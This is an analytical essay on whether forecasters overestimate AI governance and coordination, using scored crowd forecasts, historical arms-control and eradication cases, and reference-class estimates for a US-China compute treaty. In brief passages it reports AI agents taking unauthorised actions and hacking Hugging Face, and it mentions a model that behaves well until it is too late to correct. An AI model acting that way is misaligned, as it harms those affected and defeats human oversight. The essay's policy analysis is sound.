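|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue on emerging technologies | June 2022 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1% | 80 | No |
| EU publishes the AI Act | 25 May 2024 | Good Judgment Open | 16% | 40 | No |
| EU AI Act covers foundation models | End of 2025 | Metaculus | 99% | 92 | Yes |
| US and China are party to an AI treaty | Start of 2025 | Metaculus | 1% (October 2024) | Not given | No |
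| US restricts foreign access to some AI APIs | End of 2025 | Metaculus | 22% (December 2024) | 48 | No |
| Three labs jointly constrain capabilities | End of 2025 | Metaculus | 10% (mid-2025) | 58 | No |
| A leading lab pauses all training above some size | End of 2025 | Metaculus | 2.5% (mid-2025) | 85 | No |
| US or California requires a licence to train large models | End of 2025 | Metaculus | 10% | 43 | No |
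| US limits how much compute anyone may have | End of 2025 | Metaculus | 0.6% (September 2025) | 45 | No |
| Biden's reporting rules survive Trump | End of 2025 | Metaculus | 15% | 106 | No |
| Congress passes a law that regulates AI | End of 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1% | Not given | No |
| New worldwide US export controls on AI chips, cloud access or models | May to December 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 5% | Not given | No |

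The twelve crowd forecasts average 15.3%, one of the events happened, and the Brier score is 0.010. That is far better than the workshop's score, but the comparison is unfair because the crowds answered easier questions, often within months of the deadline. Without the forecast on the EU's rules on foundation models, the average is 7.6%, and none of the other eleven events happened. Even if those eleven forecasts were perfectly calibrated and independent, there would be about a 40% chance that none of the events happened.

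A forecast's accuracy depends heavily on when it was made. The forecast for restrictions on foreign access fell from 22% to 1.9% by October 2025 (93 forecasters), and the forecast for a joint statement had fallen to 0.5% by November. The last forecast before a deadline is nearly always accurate if nothing has happened, so a record of final forecasts overstates everyone's skill. A fairer test would score forecasts made one or two years ahead, when someone might have relied on them.

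Crowds also foresaw that measures would be reversed. In Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), 31 forecasters gave an 89% chance of a repeal or major change to Biden's order before November 2028, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. Forecasters at the 2023 workshop had doubted that such a rule would ever be adopted. Someone who was too pessimistic about its adoption might therefore have been roughly right about whether it would last.

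Several of the forecasts in the table failed partly because of timing. American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI risks in May 2024, less than two years after the 1% forecast expired. The US government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026, five and a half months too late for the API question. Labs began pausing some of their training that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted some model work on 18 August because of its next model's hacking ability, days after Anthropic insisted it did not need to slow down. Within two weeks Anthropic had also paused some training, after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

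Neither lab stopped altogether, so these pauses might not have counted in a forecasting question about all large training runs. But a forecaster who in 2025 thought such events nearly impossible would have been badly surprised by 2026, despite having an excellent score.

### One order, four questions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding prediction records). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance by 2030. The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

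The export directive against Anthropic came on 12 June, two days after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the directive did not count because the question was about a first release, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already on the market. The institute said it would watch what happened with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back from general release at the government's request. The event that experts gave even odds of happening by 2030 happened within weeks if a request counts, but it has still not happened if only a legal order counts.

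The directive would have failed three other forecasting questions as well, each for a different reason:

- The Metaculus question on foreign access to APIs had expired at the end of 2025.
- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered the right months, but excluded controls aimed at a single company.
- Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* needs a law or a presidential order made in 2026, and the directive was a letter from the Commerce Department.

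The most forceful action any democracy has taken against a frontier model did not count as a "yes" on any of four questions written to detect such actions. Question writers have good reason to be strict, since vague criteria lead to arguments. But governments improvise, and their improvised measures often fall outside criteria written a year earlier. A record of "no" outcomes will therefore tend to understate how much governments do.

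In December 2024, the 73 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* gave a 75% chance that this would happen before 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule came out the next month, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Forecasters were still at 65% in September 2025, although no new controls were in prospect, so many of them probably expected the abandoned rule to count. Metaculus annulled another question, about whether the government would find that a model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, after its forecasters had reached 90%.

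The panel's experts disagreed about when a restriction would come, for reasons unrelated to wording. Those who expected an early one pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and to the new powers the EU would gain in August 2026. Those who expected a late one thought that companies' own caution would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product. Events in the summer of 2026 support the first group on speed, but they also partly support the second, because the government mostly got what it wanted by asking.

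### How many questions a verdict needs

Suppose a forecaster gives each of n independent events a 15% chance. If the forecasts are right, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.85ⁿ, which is 5.4% for 18 events and 4.6% for 19. So if none happens, it takes 19 events to reject the 15% forecasts at the usual 5% significance level. It takes 59 events for forecasts of 5% and 299 for forecasts of 1%.

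The workshop's forecasts fall well short of that. Even with perfect calibration, there was a 27% chance that none of the nine already due would come true, and a 10% chance that none would if the four due this month are included. These calculations overstate how much the forecasts can show, because the questions are not independent. Five are about prominent people in one industry, and the last API item can come true only if the previous one does.

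One success that was given a 15% chance also does not show that the workshop underestimated governments, since events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven. The evidence rules out extreme views, such as that forecasters routinely gave a 50% chance to measures that never happened, but it cannot show whether forecasters were slightly too optimistic or slightly too pessimistic.

### Did the warning shots of 2026 change policy?

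Workshop participants gave a 10% chance that the United States would limit the compute used in training by 2025, but 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. Aldred reports that the idea that a warning shot could build support for politically impossible policies came up throughout the workshop. Schubert's sleepwalk bias rests on a similar idea, that people respond to visible danger more than predictions assume.

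The forecast cannot test the idea, since no such catastrophe happened in 2025. But something like one happened in 2026. The workshop defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster that prompts a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the Security Council. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Scott Bessent, a cabinet member, publicly blamed the company's management. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers wrote that the incidents "should serve as a warning shot to us all". It is debatable whether a hack that killed nobody is a disaster, but if it is, the moderate catastrophe that participants gave an 80% chance of happening by 2030 has already happened.

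The response was fast where few people had to agree. Lab employees published their statement a week after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI paused some work at four weeks, Anthropic did so at about six, and the United States and China announced their incident channel at nine. A bill that would require approval before release reached the Senate at 19 weeks. There is still no federal law and no limit on training compute.

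The absence of a limit is weak evidence against the 30% estimate. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a warning shot raises the chance of compute limits to 30% and that it leaves the chance at 10%. If no limits follow, the probability of the first view falls from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 44%. This is also only one incident, and less than five months have passed.

The largest change in American policy is a bigger problem for the argument, because it came before the hack, in response to what Mythos could do. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) called the change "sudden and significant". Forecasters who expected policy to change only after a catastrophe would have missed it. They could still call the demonstration a warning shot, but using that term for both demonstrations and disasters makes for poor forecasts.

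Even after the spring's alarm, forecasters thought binding federal rules were unlikely. In July, 820 people on Metaculus gave a 21% chance that a federal law or executive order would impose a new safety requirement on private AI companies in 2026. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* had stood at 37% in January, though with very little betting. Metaculus listed Trump's watering down of his June order as one reason for a lower forecast. The question closes on 31 December, and voluntary pledges will not count.

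People who doubt that AI warning shots will prompt governments to act often cite the pandemic. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and officials argued over whether the virus had come from a laboratory, yet there is still no worldwide ban on making viruses more dangerous. If so large a shock did not produce a ban, they argue, a hacked website will not. The comparison is fair for treaties, but the United States suspended federal funding for such research in May 2025, so the pandemic did eventually have some effect on national policy.

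A warning about a dangerous technology can also lead governments to pursue it. When physicists persuaded the British and American governments that an atomic bomb was possible, both set out to build one. An official who learns that a model can break into almost any computer may want to restrict it or to have it first, and Trump has reacted both ways in the same year. On Metaculus, 34 users gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient even if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

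How much warning shots should affect a forecast depends on how likely they are, which depends on how they are defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance to an AI event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. This implies roughly a 15% chance by 2031. If such an event raised the chance of compute limits from 10% to 30%, the overall forecast would be 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 13%. With the workshop's looser definition and 80% estimate, the same calculation gives 26%.

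These figures combine different groups and dates, so neither is a reliable forecast. But they show how two people can agree that disasters change politics and still disagree by a factor of two about how likely limits are.

### What experts want and what they expect

Critics who say that people in AI governance expect too much cooperation assume that those people mistake their hopes for predictions. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) collected evidence on this with a Policy Delphi, a survey in which experts answer over several rounds to map their disagreements. Of the 203 European specialists invited in mid-2024, 29 took part, mostly academics, policymakers and people from think tanks. They rated several statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for likelihood and once for desirability.

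| Statement | Desirable or very desirable | Likely or very likely |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance through treaties or international bodies by the end of the decade | 86% | 28% |
| Severe safety restrictions on larger and more capable models within a few years | 48% | 9% |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over ten years | None | 81% |

Experts in a study by Ojanen and colleagues rated global governance about 4.4 on average for desirability and 2.9 for probability. The study calls this a "desirability-probability gap" and found a similar one for citizens' participation in AI policy. The experts wanted treaties but mostly did not expect them. One respondent also doubted voluntary promises, writing that developers had committed to giving Britain early access to their models and then failed to do so.

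That is good evidence against the crude version of the complaint, but the experts may still have been too optimistic. More than a quarter of them thought strong global governance was likely within six years. That looks optimistic beside the 16% to 20% chance that Metaculus users gave to a treaty between the United States and China before 2030, although the two questions differ. The experts also answered on a five-point scale whose points don't correspond to exact probabilities, so nobody will be able to compute a Brier score for the panel in 2030.

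A gap between the average ratings for desirability and likelihood also doesn't rule out wishful thinking. Even if everyone on a panel rates a treaty as more desirable than likely, those who want it most might still overestimate its chances compared with those who don't care. This panel was too small to test for that by comparing the two groups, because each question got about 21 answers and only about three rated a treaty as less than desirable.

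## What the cases have in common and where AI differs

Too few forecasts about AI governance have been scored to show whether forecasters expect too much coordination, so answering the question still requires comparing AI with older attempts at coordination. The table lists the historical cases alongside the three AI cases. Its entries are judgements, and a historian could dispute several of them.

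| Case | Kind of problem | Who must agree | Gain from defecting | Checking | Enforcement | Value of partial success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Prisoner's dilemma | Two superpowers | Very large | Hard | Penalties without a veto, never tried | Low | Failed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mixed, since many states did not want the bomb | Nearly every state | Large for a few | Moderate | Sanctions, pressure from allies | High | Mostly succeeded |
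| SALT I | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Two superpowers | Moderate | Easy by satellite | Threat to resume the race | High | Succeeded, with modest limits |
| INF Treaty | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Two superpowers | Moderate | Possible with inspectors | Threat to resume the race | High | Lasted 31 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Prisoner's dilemma in Soviet eyes | Most states | Small for the US, large in Soviet eyes | Very hard | None in practice | Moderate | Signed, then broken |
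| American spelling | Matching | Millions of writers | None | Easy | Federal printing only | Moderate | Mostly failed |
| German spelling | Matching | Eight governments | None | Easy | Control of schools | Moderate | Succeeded after a partial retreat |
| Screwworm | Weakest link | Nine countries | None | Moderate | None | High, but needs a permanent barrier | Succeeded, then lost |
| Smallpox | Weakest link | Every country | None | Easy | None | High | Succeeded |
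| Polio | Weakest link | Every country | None | Hard | None | High | Unfinished |
| Montreal Protocol | Prisoner's dilemma that trade limits made a stag hunt | Main producers, then everyone | Small | Easy | Trade limits | High | Succeeded |
| Kyoto Protocol | Prisoner's dilemma | All large emitters | Large | Fairly easy | Penalty that members could escape by leaving | High | Mostly failed |
| AI compute treaty | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt, depending on the danger | US and China, then nearly everyone | Very large | Easy for huge data centres, hard for small clusters and research | Chip supply, sanctions, force | Disputed | No negotiations |
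| Pause by AI labs | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt, depending on the danger | Five or six companies in two countries | Very large | Hard | None | Low | No agreement |
| AI licensing | Weakest link within a country | Legislature, president, agency, courts | Large for rival countries without licences | Moderate | Fines and orders | Moderate | Law in China, improvised in the US |

### Features that go with success

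Six of the twelve historical cases mainly succeeded: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, SALT I, the INF Treaty, German spelling, smallpox and the Montreal Protocol. In all six, the parties had a workable way to see what the others were doing. Checking was hardest for the Baruch Plan, the Biological Weapons Convention and polio, and none of these has fully worked. Easy checking was not enough by itself. English spelling reform failed even though anybody could see whether a newspaper printed "thru".

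Cooperation was also easier when countries had little to gain from defecting. No country wanted to keep smallpox, so the eradication campaign needed no penalties. Countries had more to gain from defecting on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol's members penalized it by refusing to trade with outsiders. Under the Kyoto Protocol, members could leave without penalty.

The number of parties is a poor guide to whether they will reach an agreement. Two governments failed to agree on the Baruch Plan in 1946, while every country took part in eradicating smallpox. It mattered more whether the parties could start small. The Montreal Protocol began with a 50% cut and SALT I with a freeze on launchers, and both were worth having even if nothing followed. The Baruch Plan offered little until both sides had accepted nearly all of it.

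Twelve hand-picked cases cannot prove that any of these features caused success. If none of the table's six features had any effect, and each was present in a random half of the cases, a given feature would still line up with success or failure in at least ten of the twelve cases about 8% of the time. At least one of the six would do so about 39% of the time. Knowing the result also influences the table's entries. If Stalin had accepted the Baruch Plan, historians might now describe the gain from a secret bomb as modest.

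Coe and Vaynman credit the success of SALT I to satellites, while Cameron stresses the superpowers' wish to protect their joint dominance. Both explanations could be right, and we cannot determine from one treaty how much each factor contributed.

### The pessimists' case

Pessimists think AI belongs with the Baruch Plan because it combines the features that made the other cases hard. A lead in AI could be very valuable both commercially and militarily, and the same chips serve both purposes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart need more monitoring.

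*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their work to AI. A missile silo is large, fixed and unlike anything civilian, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The computing clusters that train frontier AI fall in between. They are about as conspicuous as silos, but one cluster may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and an army. An inspector checking a training run could therefore also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

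Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to make arms control easier, and suggest that satellites and electronic eavesdropping help to explain why most agreements date from the late twentieth century. Daley is less hopeful because software that can spot a forbidden training run can also work out a lab's research schedule from harmless-looking records, so the inspected country will release fewer of them. That makes it harder to tell whether the country is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home can use the doubt to demand more inspections. He compares this to the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from the science of detecting explosions, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

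One way to avoid intrusive inspection is to ban the civilian technology too. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers between the wars could have limited their armies by ending the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which spies could have verified, but at enormous cost to their economies. The AI equivalent is to stop making AI chips, an option Scher and colleagues rejected.

Partial restraint may also be less useful for AI than for nuclear power. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as risky as one, while a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, restraint as effective as it has been for nuclear power would not be enough.

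Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants to preserve stability while its rivals want to overturn it, and that this makes "meaningful arms control impossible". This claim is too strong, given SALT I and the INF Treaty, unless "meaningful" excludes them.

The pessimists are right about most of the individual features, but a government that secretly builds a dangerous AI might lose control of it. Governments that secretly built nuclear weapons in the 1940s did not expect the weapons to destroy their own countries by accident. In Grace's model of two rivals, enough fear of disaster turns the race into a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does. Daley describes a more modest agreement, under which the two countries would announce large training runs in advance but not limit them. He thinks this plausible if neither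 expects a small lead to last, but a country that expects a permanent advantage would not want to warn its rival.

### Technologies that societies declined to pursue

In her 2022 essay, Grace argues that people treat restraint as far stranger than it is. Everyone coordinates on not eating sand, without a treaty, because almost nobody wants to eat it. She thinks that if AI is likely to kill the people who build it, good information would produce much of the restraint that pessimists expect to come from a world government.

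Her examples of valuable technologies slowed by worries about safety or ethics include nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Without any explicit agreement, countries with very different cultures have also restricted the genetic modification of babies, and China imprisoned a scientist who tried it.

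Grace also questions whether racing is worthwhile. In one of her models, two players divide their effort between building AI and making it safe, and AI that nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom. When the opponent puts all its effort into speed, the other player still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because half of the safety benefit carries over to the opponent's AI. She says the models probably aren't very good. Still, they show that an opponent's racing is not enough to prove that one should race too.

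Maas (2022), in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken*, makes a similar case with more military examples. Governments undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage, and three countries gave up radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust". Maas thinks we underestimate how common restraint is because people forget the weapons that armies did not build. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, but many still need checking, and some will probably fail as examples of restraint. For example, he says electric cars lost out in the early 1900s partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel further.

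These lists matter for AI only if the technologies were worth about as much to the people who gave them up as AI is to those who would have to give it up. AI Impacts has tested this in three cases, and its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives the value at stake to within a factor of ten. The table adds two of Maas's cases. A challenge trial tests a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers.

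| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who could have captured it | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Nobody in particular | Little |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Power companies, in part | Little |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Vaccine makers, but only a small share | None |
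| Teller's giant bomb | No estimate | The US government | Little beyond existing bombs |
| Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes | No estimate | The governments themselves | Large for some |

Two of the three technologies that AI Impacts studied could have been worth trillions, so people don't always build whatever is valuable enough. But the benefits would have been spread over the whole world, which AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt that anybody was strongly tempted. An AI lab, by contrast, can sell what it builds. The abandoned nuclear programmes are the best match for AI's military value, but several of the countries that gave them up had American protection, and neither the United States nor China has a protector. None of the five cases combined a large private profit with a large military advantage, as frontier AI may.

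The people who could refuse these technologies also had little to gain by allowing them. A regulator who approves a dangerous vaccine trial is blamed if volunteers die but gets little credit if the trial saves lives. AI Impacts finds that this asymmetry can hold back technologies worth billions. It is mostly missing in AI, because the labs decide whether to train their own models, and the White House, which could stop them, wants to beat China. An independent licensing agency would restore the asymmetry.

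Maas concedes that several conditions for past restraint are weak or absent in AI. Some abandoned technologies needed decades of work before they would be useful, some were controlled by a single institution, and some were unpopular with the public. AI has been profitable at each step, and many companies are working on it. Climate scientists could discourage research on geoengineering because the field was still small, but AI already employs many people who would have to change careers.

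These examples refute the claim that valuable technologies are inevitable. They do much less to show that rivals would give up this one.

### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, gives several examples of sleepwalk bias, the mistake of expecting people to walk into a disaster that they will prevent. Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to prevent a revolution, and later writers expected the world to run out of resources. Many people feared that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. In Schubert's view, people acted with "determination and ingenuity" in most such cases, which the forecasters had left out. Extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will respond to it. Forecasters also mix predictions with warnings, as Kennedy did.

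In several of the historical cases, forecasters underestimated how far governments would go to limit a danger. They expected more countries to acquire nuclear weapons than did, and a weaker ozone agreement than the one governments reached. Similarly, few people in 2025 expected the Trump administration to restrict a frontier model before anyone had died.

Schubert chose his examples, however, and counterexamples are easy to find. Governments saw the Second World War coming and did not prevent it, and fishing fleets emptied major fisheries despite warnings. The screwworm's return to Texas was just as foreseeable. As one of Schubert's readers pointed out, a fair test would need a representative sample of warnings, which nobody seems to have collected.

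The year-2000 problem is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But little went wrong in Italy or South Korea either, though both had prepared much less, so the danger may have been smaller than people feared.

Another difficulty is that reacting to a danger does not always take coordination. A bank that repaired its software in 1999 protected itself whatever other banks did, and a farmer who adopted better seed gained from it at once. So even if sleepwalk bias is real, it may be weak evidence about whether rivals will accept joint limits. It is more relevant to measures that one government or company can take alone, which fits the quick reactions of 2026.

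Schubert claims only that the bias is one reason to be less pessimistic, and other reasons could outweigh it. He also suspects that people fail to distinguish dangers that others can see and deal with from dangers they can't, so they underestimate sleepwalking in some cases and overestimate it in more. AI could pose either kind of danger. The hacks of 2026 were visible, but a model that behaves well until it is too late to correct it would give no warning.

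### What people remember

People who argue about coordination rarely start from a fair sample. Failures such as American spelling reform make better stories than routine successes, such as a letter from Peru reaching Japan under a postal system that governments first agreed in 1874. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at cooperation, 70 are routine and succeed, and 30 are ambitious and fail. If people remember one in twenty of the successes and half of the failures, they recall 3.5 successes and 15 failures. They would estimate the success rate at 19% when it is 70%.

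Correcting that error would not make an AI treaty look much more likely, because the forgotten successes mostly solved matching problems, in which nobody gains by cheating. The success rate for the ambitious attempts in this example is still zero.

Selection can also make the record of coordination look too good, as with the signed treaties and the published eradication campaigns. Proposals that no government took up are even harder to find. And if the Cold War had ended in a large enough nuclear war, nobody would be compiling the record.

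### One question, three reference classes

One forecasting question is whether the United States and China will sign an agreement limiting the computing power used to train AI by the end of 2030, about four years from now. The answer depends heavily on which past cases a forecaster counts.

One option is to count arms races. Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) listed 13 since 1840, and when the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editor added how each race had ended. Of the 12 that were over, five ended in war, four petered out and three ended in arms control. That suggests a 25% chance of arms control, but it doesn't account for the deadline. The three races took 6, 12 and 14 years to reach limits. If the AI race began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it will be eight years old at the end of 2030. Only one of the 12 races (about 8%) had ended in limits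 by that age. Dividing the three successes by the 12 races' combined 139 years gives 2.2% a year, which also comes to about 8% over four years.

Even 8% may be too high. All three races that ended in limits were naval, and spies can count battleships. None of the five finished races on land or in the air ended in limits. Two of the three naval races ended largely through the same agreement, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, so they are hardly independent cases. Under that treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan stopped building new battleships for ten years, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race*. That halt is the closest precedent for governments agreeing to an AI pause.

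The time that past agreements took gives a higher estimate. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in May 2024, about six years and seven months before the deadline. Of six nuclear and biological agreements (the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, SALT I, SALT II, the INF Treaty and New START), three went from first proposal or talks to signature within that time, though SALT II only just did. The chance would then be 50%. But all six were signed, so 50% applies only if the talks succeed, and the 2024 meeting was not about limits. If only a quarter of such efforts succeed, as with Huntington's races, the chance falls to about 12%.

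A third forecaster might want the success rate of all treaty proposals, but nobody has counted them. Twelve well-documented ones are those six agreements, the Baruch Plan, the failed inspection protocol for biological weapons, the Montreal Protocol, and the pandemic, plastics and high seas treaties. Governments signed three of the twelve, or 25% again, within about four years of the first proposal or talks: the Biological Weapons Convention, New START and the Montreal Protocol. However, governments backed all twelve, and no government has yet proposed a limit on training compute. If one in ten proposals from outside government reached formal talks, which is an invented figure, the chance would fall to 2.5%.

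| Reference class | Simple answer | What it leaves out | Adjusted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms races that ended in limits | 25% | The deadline | About 8% |
| Time from first talks to signature | 50% | Talks that fail | About 12% |
| Treaty proposals | 25% | Proposals that no government has made | About 2.5% |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 20, although they all draw on much the same history. Every adjustment lowers the estimate, because the simple counts include only the cases that got furthest or allow them unlimited time. The adjusted estimates still differ by a factor of five and rest on tiny samples, so they support only a rough estimate of 5% to 10%. Metaculus users gave a higher probability, 26%, to a US-China AI treaty before 2030, but weaker agreements would count toward that forecast.

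If the two governments opened formal negotiations on training limits in early 2027, the invented one-in-ten step would drop out of the last calculation, and the estimate would rise from 2.5% to 25%.
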